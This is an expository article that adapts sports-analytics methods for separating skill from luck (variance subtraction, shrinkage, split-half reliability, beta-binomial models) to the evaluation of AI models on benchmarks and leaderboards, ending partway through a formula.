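# Separating luck from skill: methods from sports analytics and their use in evaluating AI models

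## Skill, circumstance and chance in a score

The result of a contest depends on the competitors' skill, the conditions they face and luck. Sports analysts have spent decades working out how much each contributes, mainly to tell whether the team with the better record is the better team, and whether a player who had a great year will have another. People who rank artificial intelligence (AI) models by test scores have a similar problem. The gaps between the top models are often small, and companies decide which model to buy partly based on those gaps.

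The Houston Astros won the American League West, one of Major League Baseball's six divisions, on the last day of the 2026 season. ESPN's *MLB Standings 2026* (2026) lists them with 81 wins and 81 losses, one win ahead of the Texas Rangers. That day the Astros beat the Athletics and the Rangers lost to the Minnesota Twins, according to Field Level Media's *MLB roundup* (2026). If both results had been reversed, the Rangers would have won the division. One win is small compared with the effect of luck over a season. A team with an even chance of winning each of its 162 games would typically finish about six wins above or below 81.

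Eight weeks later Arena (2026), a website where the public votes between answers from two unnamed models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1,527 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. On the scale such ratings usually use, a seven-point lead means that voters who express a preference should prefer Carbon about 51 times in 100. Another version of the table, from about the same time, gives the leader 1,526 plus or minus 10, on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522 plus or minus 5, on 20,779. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains that these margins are 95% confidence intervals. The two intervals overlap, so Arena gave both models the same range of possible ranks, first to third. As with the Astros, the question is whether the leader is better or whether a fresh batch of games or votes could easily reverse the order.

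### How AI models are scored

Most AI evaluations resemble an exam. An item is one question or task. A run is one complete attempt by a model at an item or at the whole set. A judge, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the score is usually the share of items on which it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls these parts the task, trial and grader. It recommends several runs of each item because a model's output varies, so the model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next.

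GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester sends each question with a short instruction, and a program extracts the chosen letter from the reply. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, found that evaluators all word the instruction differently. When it tried different wordings and settings on OpenAI's model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions.

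Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, have more parts. Each item in SWE-bench Verified is a reported fault in a real Python project, which the model has to find and repair. A repair passes if the software tests that were failing now succeed and the others still do. The model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. As Anthropic's engineers point out, an agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

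Faulty grading can greatly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another test of agents. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading program rejected 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness that made them impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

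Public arenas don't use a fixed list of items. A visitor types any question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one or declares a tie. So each comparison has its own item and, in effect, its own judge, and no two models face quite the same opponents. Arena combines these votes into a single table by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength number.

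### An equation for a score

Developers of coding agents often watch a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why, as Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google observe in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. The possible reasons fall under three heads:

observed score = true skill + circumstance + chance

The observed score is the recorded result. True skill is the score a competitor would average over endless repetitions under stated conditions. Circumstance is a lasting condition outside the competitor that affects the score, such as the ballpark a baseball player plays in or the harness used to run an AI model. Chance is whatever would make the score differ if the same competitor repeated the task under the same conditions or got other tasks of the same kind. This division follows *Meta-Analytics* (Franks, D'Amour and colleagues, 2016), which attributes the variation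 in players' basketball and hockey statistics to skill, context (such as teammates) and chance.

Chance and circumstance can affect a score by similar amounts but need different remedies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per item varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Averaging over more runs reduces this chance variation. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers kept the model, harness and items constant on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computer tasks, and varied only the computing resources available to each attempt. Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest settings. More runs at the tightest setting would not have revealed that gap, because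 they would all have had the same resource limit.

Whether a factor counts as circumstance or chance depends on how the scores are collected. Anthropic's engineers noticed, but did not measure, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses. If a tester always works at the same quiet hour, the time of day is a circumstance that raises the score. Spreading the runs over many hours and days turns it into chance, which averages out. Similarly, in baseball, a storm moved the Boston Red Sox's last game of the 2026 regular season from Boston to Florida. The change of park is a circumstance in that one game, but over a career such accidents mostly cancel out.

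To measure how much each source contributes, analysts use variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It has a convenient property that ordinary distances lack: the variances of independent sources add up. Suppose that skill puts a competitor either 3 points above average or 3 below, and that luck, independently, adds 4 points or takes 4 away. Four results are then equally common: +7, −1, +1 and −7. Their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25. The variance of skill alone is 9 and of luck alone 16, and 9 + 16 = 25. The reason is general. If *a* and *b* are the two deviations from average, then

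(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*

and when they are independent, the positive and negative values of the product *ab* cancel on average. So an analyst who knows the total variance and the part due to chance can find the rest by subtraction.

A circumstance that shifts every competitor's score equally adds nothing to the variance between them. A strict judge who takes five points off every model, for example, doesn't change the ranking. Circumstances can change the ranking when they differ between models or affect them differently. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a large collection of standard packages, and under a tight memory limit they fail during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. Anthropic's engineers conclude that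 the resource limit determines which model's habits happen to succeed. Because the effect of the limit depends on the model, the equation can't use a fixed amount for circumstance and needs a further term for the combination of model and circumstance. Franks and colleagues include a similar term for effects specific to one player in one season, and generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, handles many such terms at once.

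### Reliability and regression to the mean

This arithmetic was known before either field used it. In 1886 the English scientist Francis Galton published a study of the heights of parents and their grown children. On average, the children's heights were about two thirds as far from the mean as their parents', so parents two inches above average could expect a child about an inch and a third above it. Galton called this regression towards mediocrity, and statisticians now call it regression to the mean. It occurs in scores of any kind because extreme results usually involve some luck. That luck does not carry over to the next attempt, so the next result tends to be less extreme.

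Psychologists faced the same problem with exams. They treated a pupil's mark as a true score plus an error, and used reliability to measure how far marks could be trusted. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example with 3 and 4 points, it is 9/25, or 0.36. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson in 1937, and Lee Cronbach in 1951, published formulas for estimating reliability from how consistently people answer the items of a single test.

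Baseball analysts call true skill "true talent". In the discussion under *Tango's 11 points to think about* (2004), a post by the analyst TangoTiger, one contributor used an example to connect reliability and regression. If hitters' batting averages over one set of 500 at-bats have a correlation of 0.5 with their averages over another, the reliability of one set is 0.5, and on average half of a hitter's distance from the group average is luck. A player who hits .300 in a league that averages .250 is therefore most likely about a .275 hitter. Analysts call this adjustment toward the group average shrinkage.

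Another contributor called the correction absurd because a regular player's talent does not depend on how other people hit. That is true of the talent, but the best estimate of it does depend on other hitters. Mediocre hitters far outnumber great ones, so an outstanding average more often belongs to a somewhat lesser player with good luck than to a still greater one with bad luck. The estimate can be wrong about any particular player, and the correction is small for a player with a long record. TangoTiger put it at only about 10% for a hitter with 1,800 plate appearances, or turns at bat.

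A second objection is that true talent is an abstraction nobody can ever observe. This seems harder to dismiss in baseball than in AI evaluation, because nobody can replay a season and players age. AI evaluators can, at least in principle, run an unchanged model on the same items a thousand times under the same conditions, and so get as close to the average over endless repetitions as their budget allows.

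Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, popularized a simpler form of the equation, outcome = skill + luck, in his book *The Success Equation* (2012). *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory*, a blog post that applies the book's method to four sports, uses the same form. With only two terms, analysts have to count the effect of a helpful ballpark as either skill or luck, so the longer equation is safer for AI scores.

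By 2016 academics had paid little attention to the reliability of sports statistics, and Franks and colleagues noted that most of the work was on blogs. Their measure, discrimination, is the share of the variance between players in one season that is not due to chance. It is low for three-point shooting percentage in basketball, where chance accounts for more than half of the differences between players in a season because their true percentages are close together. But high discrimination doesn't guarantee that a statistic measures skill, because anything that lasts through the season counts as real, including the effect of helpful teammates. The statistic may also be useless. Franks and colleagues give the example of the zip code of a player's birthplace, which is perfectly reliable but has nothing to do with the player's value to a team. An AI benchmark could likewise separate models very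 consistently by their harnesses, or by an ability nobody needs.

### Ballparks and harnesses

AI researchers have mostly taken these ideas from statistics and educational testing. Anthropic and Epoch AI do not base their arguments on sport, apart from a passing reference to "shots on goal" in the Anthropic guide. The parallels in this table are therefore an analogy that still has to be tested, and a method that works in sport may fail in AI where a parallel does not hold.

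| In sport | In AI evaluation | What they have in common | Where the match may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season length | Number of items and runs | More of it averages out chance | More runs on the same items do not remove the luck of which items the test contains |
| Ballpark | Harness and computing resources | A lasting condition that raises or lowers scores | Both teams in a game share the park; two models may have different harnesses |
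| Referee | Judge | Decides what counts as success | A grading program can make the same mistake in every run |
| Opponents | Item difficulty | Success against weak opposition proves less | Opponents adapt; the items of a fixed benchmark do not |

The parallel between games and benchmark questions is the easiest to quantify. Over 162 games, chance typically moves an average team's winning percentage by about 4 percentage points. Over the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, it typically moves a score near 77% by about 3. One pass through the benchmark is therefore roughly as informative as one baseball season, and a lead of a point or two means about as much in either. Chance has a larger effect in shorter contests, such as the best-of-three series the Astros played after winning their division. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* quotes Billy Beane, then general manager of the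 Oakland Athletics, as saying that his job was to get the team to the playoffs and that what happened after that was luck.

The comparison in the ballpark row looks weaker. A baseball park affects both teams in a game, so the better team on the day still tends to win. When two AI companies each publish a score from their own harness and machines, it is as if each team had played its whole season in a different park and nobody had recorded the dimensions. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points on agent benchmarks until testers have documented and matched the setups.

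### Credit and prediction

How much of a score counts as luck depends partly on how the score will be used. Franks and colleagues distinguish attribution, which credits a player with a share of what the team achieved, from acquisition, the decision to sign or keep a player. A voter for an end-of-season award need not care whether the player could repeat the performance or even, they suggest, how much of it was chance. A team about to sign the player mainly needs to know whether the performance will repeat, so it treats lucky shots and help from teammates as noise, although they are part of the signal for the voter.

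Three-point shooting shows how much credit for past results can differ from a prediction of future ones. Lucky shots still score points and decide games, so they should all count towards a player's credit for the season. But a team deciding what to offer the shooter for next year should heavily discount an exceptional percentage, because some of it is probably luck.

The American League Central had a finish as close as the Astros' in 2026. The Cleveland Guardians won it with 85 wins to the Chicago White Sox's 84. Yet the White Sox had outscored their opponents by 56 runs and the Guardians by only 11, according to ESPN. Cleveland keeps the title whatever the cause, but the scoring margins give some reason to think Chicago would win more games if the two teams started again.

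The distinction Franks and colleagues draw also applies to AI, which they do not discuss. Suppose a model solves a famous open problem once in a thousand runs. A history of AI's achievements should include that result, but a company that plans to run the model once per customer request needs to know that the other 999 runs failed.

Whether circumstance counts as skill or noise also depends on how the score will be used. Suppose a developer reports a score obtained with its own harness. The harness's contribution is noise for a buyer who will put the model into different software, but it counts as skill for a buyer who subscribes to the finished product, which includes the harness. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. The two tests may rank the same models differently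 without either being wrong.

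## Comparing the spread of results with what chance would produce

A league of equally good teams would still have a first place and a last place. Palmer (2017) simulated a thousand seasons of such a league in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, using the real schedule for 30 teams and deciding every game by a coin flip. The simulated win totals had a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 6.35 wins, while real win totals from 2011 to 2016 had a standard deviation of 10.95. Chance alone can't account for the larger spread, and subtracting the variance of the simulated totals from the variance of the real ones gives an estimate of how much the teams really differ.

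### The baseball calculation

Tom Tango, the analyst who posts as TangoTiger, turned this subtraction into a recipe. The statistician Andrew Gelman reproduces an account of it by another baseball analyst, Phil Birnbaum, in *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*. The data are the records of all teams that played at least 160 games in a season up to 2009. Their winning percentages had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins a season. If chance alone decided games, the binomial formula, which describes counts of independent successes, would give the standard deviation over *g* games:

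√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*g*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/162) ≈ 0.039

Here *p* is the probability of winning, one half for an average team. Subtracting the squares leaves the variance of true skill:

0.070² − 0.039² ≈ 0.0034

The square root of 0.0034 is 0.058, so a team's true strength is typically about 9 wins a season above or below average. The reliability of one season's record is 0.0034/0.0049, or about 0.69, so chance accounts for about 31% of the variance.

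Tango then uses the result to correct a team's record. Chance and skill contribute equally after about 74 games, so Tango adds 74 imaginary games, half of them wins, to the team's actual record. A record of 100 wins and 62 losses becomes 137–99, a winning percentage of .581, or 94 wins in a full season. A 2–6 start becomes 39–43, or .476.

Birnbaum doubted that the same 74 games could suit both a full season and an eight-game start, but the algebra showed that they do. If *t*² is the variance of skill, the reliability after *g* games is

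*t*²/(*t*² + 0.25/*g*) = *g*/(*g* + 0.25/*t*²)

and 0.25/*t*² is about 74 however many games the team has played. Reliability is therefore 162/236, or 0.69, after a full season and 8/82, about 0.10, after eight games. Adding the same number of games moves the short record much further towards the average. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that insurance actuaries use the same formula to decide how much weight to give a customer's own claims history.

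Gelman concluded that the baseball analysts had rediscovered a standard technique, "hierarchical Bayes with a point estimate for the group-level variance". A hierarchical model treats each team's skill as a draw from a league-wide distribution and estimates that distribution from all the teams together. Gelman added that if the model is right, its estimates have the lowest mean squared error, so different derivations will arrive at the same answer. Using a point estimate is a weakness because the method treats 0.058 as exact. This does little harm when the estimate comes from decades of baseball records, but it could do a lot when the estimate comes from 20 competitors.

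Other simplifications matter less. Tango assumes every team has an even chance of winning each game, but Birnbaum calculated that even a .600 team, good enough to win a pennant, has 96% of the variance of a .500 team. Another commenter objected that games are not independent, since one team's win is another's loss. Palmer's simulation includes that dependence and gives a standard deviation of 6.35 wins, compared with 6.36 from the formula.

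One reader objected to the word "luck" on the grounds that even a coin toss has physical causes, so what analysts call luck may only be whatever they failed to measure. Birnbaum replied that analysts calculate luck from a theoretical model of the game and attribute the rest to talent, rather than defining luck as whatever is left unexplained.

Later results also support the method. Palmer ran a second simulation in which the teams' true strengths had a standard deviation of 9 wins. Simulated teams that won about 90 games had an average true strength of 86.5 wins. Since 1901, real teams that won 89 to 91 games in a season have averaged 86.6 wins the next year.

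### How few teams stand apart

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied the same subtraction to 1,503 seasons of 198 basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball leagues in 84 countries. Their coefficient is

φ = (*s*² − σ²)/*s*²

where *s*² is the observed variance of the teams' final points and σ² is the variance that equally skilled teams would produce. This is an estimate of reliability under another name. The calculation of σ² allows for home advantage, which is considerable: over nine seasons of Brazil's top soccer league, home teams won half the matches and visitors a quarter. Aoki and colleagues then simulated each season with equal teams to find the range that would contain φ 95% of the time. If the real φ fell inside that range, they classed the season as random.

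Differences in skill were detectable in every basketball season, more than 99% of volleyball seasons, about 93% of soccer seasons and 82% of handball seasons. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the number of scoring events explains this order. Soccer matches in their data average 2.62 goals, so one lucky goal can decide a match, whereas a weaker basketball team would need to be lucky many times to win.

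They also counted how many teams they had to remove before the remaining results looked random. They removed the team whose points were furthest from the average, deleted its matches, recalculated φ, and repeated this until φ fell inside the random range. On average, they had to remove half the teams in basketball and 40% in volleyball, but only 19% in soccer and 14% in handball. In Spain's top soccer league, they removed an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams, including Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine.

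These counts probably understate how many teams really differ. Removing the most extreme records shrinks the spread even in a league where all teams are equal, and the simulated range is not adjusted for that. Real differences are also harder to detect with fewer teams left. The Spanish result is therefore good evidence that two clubs were far ahead of the others, but weaker evidence that the others were equally good.

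The coefficient can also be negative, which means teams finished closer together than they would by chance. The most extreme case was Algeria's top soccer league in 2014–15, with φ at −1.93. With four rounds to go, all 16 teams could still win the title. Aoki and colleagues say negative values may come from collusion or from something that offsets early results later in the season, but they could not explain the Algerian case. The authorities suspended that season after a projectile thrown by fans killed a player.

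### The paradox of skill

If every team in a league improves and the weaker ones improve most, the variance of skill falls while the variance of chance stays the same. Luck then accounts for more of the final standings, even though everyone is playing better. Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill.

Baseball standings have moved in this direction. By Palmer's calculation, the standard deviation of team skill fell from 15.3 wins in 1901–1910 to 8.9 in 2011–2016, while that of luck barely changed, from 6.1 to 6.4. Squaring the figures shows that chance accounted for about 14% of the variance in the first period and 34% in the last. (Palmer describes skill and luck as almost equal over a modern season, but that compares standard deviations, which do not add up. In variance, skill still counts for about twice as much.)

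Similarly, the spread in batting averages due to skill fell from 30 points to 21 over the same period (a point is one thousandth), while the spread due to luck stayed at 21. Palmer infers that the average hitter has probably improved, which makes it harder to stand out, but adds that some of the decline may come from power hitters who accept a lower average to hit more home runs. On a broader measure of batting that includes walks and power, the spread of skill stayed fairly constant until a recent dip. A narrower spread does not by itself prove that players have improved, because the spread would also narrow if the best players got worse.

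AI evaluators can check this more easily, since a fixed set of questions does not get harder as the models improve. The paradox matters in practice because chance can change the ranking of closely matched models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models that averaged 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2% on 200 questions over several runs. The researchers then drew one run per question for each model and ranked the models on the results, repeating this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of these draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs, partly because neighbouring models had such similar scores. Experiments described later in this reference show that the variance between frontier models has since become smaller still.

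### Single matches and whole seasons

How much luck matters in a sport also depends on whether we look at one match or the final table. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, measured the luck in a single match. In their model, each team has a fixed skill, its performance varies randomly around that skill from match to match, and the team that performs better wins. If the random variation has variance 1 and skill across teams has variance σ², their measure of luck is 1/(1 + σ²), which equals 1 when all teams are equally good.

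| Sport | Games in a season | Luck in one match, 2015–2017, from Gilbert and Wells | Chance's share of season variance in the 2010s, calculated from Palmer | Games after which skill and chance contribute equally, calculated from Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 162 | 0.90 | 34% | 81 |
| Basketball | 82 | 0.68–0.76 | 13% | 11 |
| American football | 16 | 0.62–0.75 | 42% | 13 |

Luck affects a single baseball game much more than a football game, yet baseball standings reflect less luck because a baseball season has ten times as many games. Basketball and football are about equally lucky per game, within the uncertainty of the estimates, but a basketball season has five times as many games, so its standings also reflect less luck than football's. A single basketball game is still weak evidence of which team is better. Aoki and colleagues fitted a separate model to five seasons of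 professional basketball in the United States and estimated that the weaker team won 36% of the time.

All these figures apply only to the competitors in the data. Gilbert and Wells estimated the luck in a game of chess at 0.64, from games among about 7,000 of the world's top players. The figure would be very different for a world champion playing a beginner. Similarly, adding ten weak old models to an AI leaderboard would raise its reliability without making comparisons among the top models any more trustworthy.

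### A first estimate for an AI leaderboard

The same arithmetic works on a table of benchmark scores. Consider an invented leaderboard on which 20 models each answer 500 questions once. The mean score is 70%, and the scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. If each answer were an independent coin flip with a 70% chance of success, chance alone would give

√(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05 points

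The observed variance is 9.0 and the chance variance is 4.2, which leaves 4.8 for true skill. The standard deviation of true skill is therefore about 2.2 points, and the reliability is 4.8/9.0, or about 0.53. If the top model scored 76%, shrinkage would move the estimate of its skill nearly halfway back to the mean, to about 73.2%. Skill and chance contribute equally to the observed variance after about 440 questions, compared with 74 games in baseball, because these models differ much less in true skill than baseball teams do. A test of 2,000 questions would raise the reliability to about 0.82.

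This is only a first estimate. Twenty equal models would show a standard deviation between about 1.4 and 2.7 points in 95% of cases, so the observed 3.0 is good evidence that the models differ. The size of the difference is far less certain. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution of scores, the 95% range for the reliability is about 0.2 to 0.8. Gelman's remark about the point estimate applies here, since a buyer would treat the leader very differently at a reliability of 0.2 than at 0.8.

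### When attempts are not coin flips

The figure of 2.05 points also depends on the coin-flip assumption, which can overstate or understate the role of chance. A model that always solved the same 350 of the 500 questions and failed the other 150 would score exactly 70% in every run, so repeating the test would show no variation. The 2.05 points would then reflect only the chance involved in which questions were on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the variation between a model's answers to the same question. The binomial figure covers both for a single run. But models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, so some of the data noise affects them all alike and cancels when they are compared.

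Related questions cause the opposite error. If 20 questions depend on the same obscure fact, a model that does not know it may fail all 20, and the tester learns little more from them than from one question. Siska et al. (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that models' results on different questions were correlated, partly because the questions had similar meanings and partly because models shared points of failure. Allowing for these correlations could change the rankings on major benchmarks.

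Repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek studied repeated evaluations on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics problems) and Toolathlon (a test of agents that use software tools). Results varied more than binomial sampling predicts, a pattern statisticians call overdispersion. They say this often happens in repeated evaluations, especially of agents.

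They began with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that gives each competitor an ability and each item a difficulty. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, write a version of it as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + θ − δ

where *p* is the chance that a system succeeds on an item, α sets the overall level, θ is the system's ability and δ the item's difficulty. An ordinary binomial model treats every run of that system on that item as a separate coin flip with probability *p*. The beta-binomial model first draws a probability from a distribution centred on *p*, and then uses it for all the runs. A number called the concentration, κ, controls how tightly the distribution clusters around *p*. When κ is small, a system may be much better or worse at a particular item than its ability and the item's difficulty would suggest, and its runs on that item tend to succeed or fail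 together.

The correlation between two such runs is 1/(κ + 1). Over *n* runs per item, the variance of the average is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)/(κ + 1)

With one run per item the factor is 1, so this kind of overdispersion doesn't affect the invented leaderboard. If its 500 answers instead came from 100 questions with five runs each, and κ were 3, the correlation would be 0.25 and the factor would be 2. The chance variance would double from 4.2 to 8.4, leaving only 0.6 of the observed variance of 9.0 for skill. The reliability would then be about 0.07, not the 0.53 a tester would calculate by treating all 500 answers as independent.

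On both benchmarks the beta-binomial model fitted the data markedly better. The agents' rankings hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but Buran and Čadek found that standard approaches substantially underestimate the uncertainty. These stable rankings are compatible with *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, in which 29.3% of single-run rankings came out differently, because a fresh set of runs may reverse two close competitors even when changing the statistical model leaves the order almost intact. A tester who underestimates the uncertainty may report the right leader with far too much confidence in its lead.

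Simecek and colleagues found the same pattern when ten inexpensive models searched for 95 known security flaws, with four passes under each of two conditions. The beta-binomial model again predicted results much better than the binomial one, by about seven standard errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately found that a beta-binomial model also fitted best for results from GAIA, a test of AI assistants.

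The beta-binomial model also has limits. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a related model for repeated runs of one system, and acknowledge that it assumes the runs are independent once the chance of success on an item is known. A server fault that spoils a whole batch of runs would break that assumption. Better modelling also cannot make up for a small number of problems. On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, with five runs on each, their 95% intervals for measures such as the chance of solving a problem 60 times in a row were 25 to 30 points wide.

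### One competitor's luck and lasting circumstances

Reliability describes a group, so even with the right variance for chance, it can't be used to identify which members were lucky. In Palmer's second simulation, about 71% of the teams that won 89 to 91 games had won more than their true strength would predict. The rest had matched it or been unlucky, and the standings don't show which teams were which. For the invented leader that scored 76%, the best estimate of its true score is 73.2%, but the true score would typically be about 1.5 points higher or lower than that. To find out whether that model was lucky, a tester needs more evidence about it, such as its results on new questions.

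The subtraction counts lasting circumstances as skill, as does the discrimination measure of Franks and colleagues. Gilbert and Wells criticise Mauboussin's use of raw win rates because a team that happens to face strong opponents wins fewer games, and the calculation treats the shortfall as a difference in ability. Aoki and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing leagues in which every team plays every other at least twice.

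AI leaderboards often lack that balance. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that close ranks on public agent leaderboards are often not enough to identify a winner, and that the rules for repeated attempts or the source of the grading labels can change a system's score. Suppose that half of the 20 invented models, chosen without regard to ability, ran in a harness that raised their scores by 2 points, and the other half ran in one that lowered them by 2. The harnesses would contribute a variance of 4.0, so only 0.8 of the 4.8 attributed to skill after the subtraction would come from the models themselves.

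## Repeating the measurement

An analyst who doubts the binomial formula can estimate the effect of luck directly by measuring the same competitors twice. If the second set of scores puts them in nearly the same order, with nearly the same gaps between them, luck had little effect on the first set. If the first set doesn't help predict the second, the differences in the first scores were mostly due to luck.

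### Splitting a record in half

An analyst can't replay a baseball season, but can split its plate appearances into two roughly equivalent measures of every hitter. One Baseball Prospectus writer took this idea from graduate school lessons on measurement, after previously choosing the minimum number of plate appearances for a study by what "sounds about right". FanGraphs' *Don't Trust Stats This Week* describes one way to make the split. The analyst separates each hitter's even-numbered plate appearances from the odd-numbered ones, computes the statistic for each half, and checks how strongly the halves correlate. Analysts call this split-half reliability.

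The correlation measures reliability because luck in one half has nothing to do with luck in the other. All that a hitter's two scores have in common is skill. If *t*² is the variance of skill across hitters and *e*² the chance variance in half a season, the correlation between halves is

*r* = *t*²/(*t*² + *e*²)

which is the definition of reliability, applied to half a season. A full season has twice as much data and therefore half the chance variance. In general, a record *n* times as long has a reliability of

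*t*²/(*t*² + *e*²/*n*) = *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. For two halves it becomes 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so if the halves of a season correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the whole season is 0.67. Tango's rule of 74 games is another form of the formula. One baseball game has a reliability of 1/75, and putting *n* = 162 into the formula gives 0.69 again.

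Turned round, the formula gives the number of repetitions a tester needs. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, the number is

*n* = 4(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose a group of AI models takes the same benchmark twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. Averaging four runs would then give a reliability of 0.8. Reaching the same reliability would take 16 runs if the correlation were 0.2, and two if it were 0.67.

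Baseball writers often use a lower threshold. When they say that a statistic has "stabilized", they usually mean that its reliability has reached 0.5. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* uses the same threshold to decide how far to shrink a player's record. Half of the variance between players is still luck when reliability is 0.5, so "stabilized" seems too strong.

Each way of splitting the plate appearances also gives a slightly different value, as FanGraphs' *A New Way to Look at Sample Size* points out. Lee Cronbach's formula, now called Cronbach's alpha, avoids this by in effect averaging over all possible splits.

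The difference is larger when the two halves come from different times. Even- and odd-numbered plate appearances fall in the same weeks, with the same teammates and injuries, so the effects of those conditions are counted as part of the hitter's skill. If the analyst instead compares April through June with July through September, an injury or a trade in midsummer lowers the correlation. Psychologists call the correlation from the second comparison test-retest reliability. It tends to be lower, but it better shows a team whether a performance will last. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't get injured or improve with practice. If its runs in March agree with each other but not with its runs in June, the likely cause is the harness, the servers or the judge.

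AI researchers have also used split halves to check whether noise could be hiding a pattern. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how adding irrelevant text to a question changed a model's chance of answering correctly, using 20 attempts at each question with the text and 20 without. The correlations between models were close to zero, suggesting that the text affected different models on different questions. But noisy measurements also push correlations towards zero, so the researchers randomly split each model's attempts into halves and correlated the halves across questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the average correlation was 0.73, and after the Spearman-Brown correction all eight models reached at least 0.75. With measurements that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as 0.22 or more, so noise alone can't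 explain the near-zero results.

### Skill in fantasy sports

In fantasy sports, players pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform in real games. American law generally treats a contest for money as gambling if chance predominates over skill. Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) studied which predominates in fantasy sports in *Luck and the Law*, using two seasons of results from FanDuel, a company that runs such contests. FanDuel had an interest in the answer and paid for part of the work, but it had no editorial control.

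They plotted each player's share of wins in the first half of the season against the share in the second half. If only luck mattered, players with many games would all end up near the point where both shares are one half. If only skill mattered, each player would do equally well in both halves, and the points would lie along a diagonal line. Getty and colleagues compared the variance along the diagonal, *A*, with the variance across it, *B*, and defined

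*R*\* = 1 − *B*/*A*

so that 0 means pure luck and 1 pure skill. This turns out to be the Spearman-Brown formula again. If each half has variance *v* and the covariance between halves is *c*, then *A* = *v* + *c* and *B* = *v* − *c*, which makes *R*\* equal to 2*c*/(*v* + *c*). Since *r* = *c*/*v*, that is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Apart from some weighting of the players, *R*\* is the reliability of a full season's record.

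Players tended to quit after a run of losses, so their last few games made them look worse than they were, especially if they had played little. To correct for this, Getty and colleagues dropped every player's last five games. Even then, the least active group won only 48% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the most active. Real players' line-ups also beat randomly generated ones between 62% and 95% of the time, depending on the sport and on how the researchers generated the random line-ups.

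Skill clearly matters, then, but whether it predominates depends on how much someone plays. *R*\* reached one half after about 5 games in fantasy basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. A hockey contest is therefore mostly luck for someone who enters it for a week but mostly skill over a whole season. A court that asks whether the contest is one of luck or skill needs to specify the number of games.

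Getty and colleagues also calculated *R*\* for the four professional leagues. As they expected, basketball came out close to pure skill and hockey had the most luck. They could not explain why American football also came out as largely skill despite its 16-game season. By Palmer's figures, chance accounts for 42% of the variance in football standings.

The weighting may explain part of the gap, if professional teams were weighted the same way as fantasy players. The weights are inversely proportional to *w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of games won, so a 14–2 team counts more than twice as much as an 8–8 team. A 14–2 team also necessarily lies far along the diagonal. In baseball, where few teams win more than 60% of their games, the weights hardly matter.

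### Discrimination and stability

A low correlation between one season and the next can mean that the statistic is mostly luck, or that players really changed. Franks and colleagues separate the two. In the simplest version of their model, a player's statistic in one season is the overall average plus four deviations, each with its own variance:

- *L*, lasting differences between players
- *Y*, changes from year to year that affect the whole league
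- *I*, changes in an individual player from one season to another, including changes in the player's team
- *C*, chance

Discrimination, the measure described earlier, and a second measure, stability, are then

discrimination = (*L* + *I*)/(*L* + *I* + *C*)

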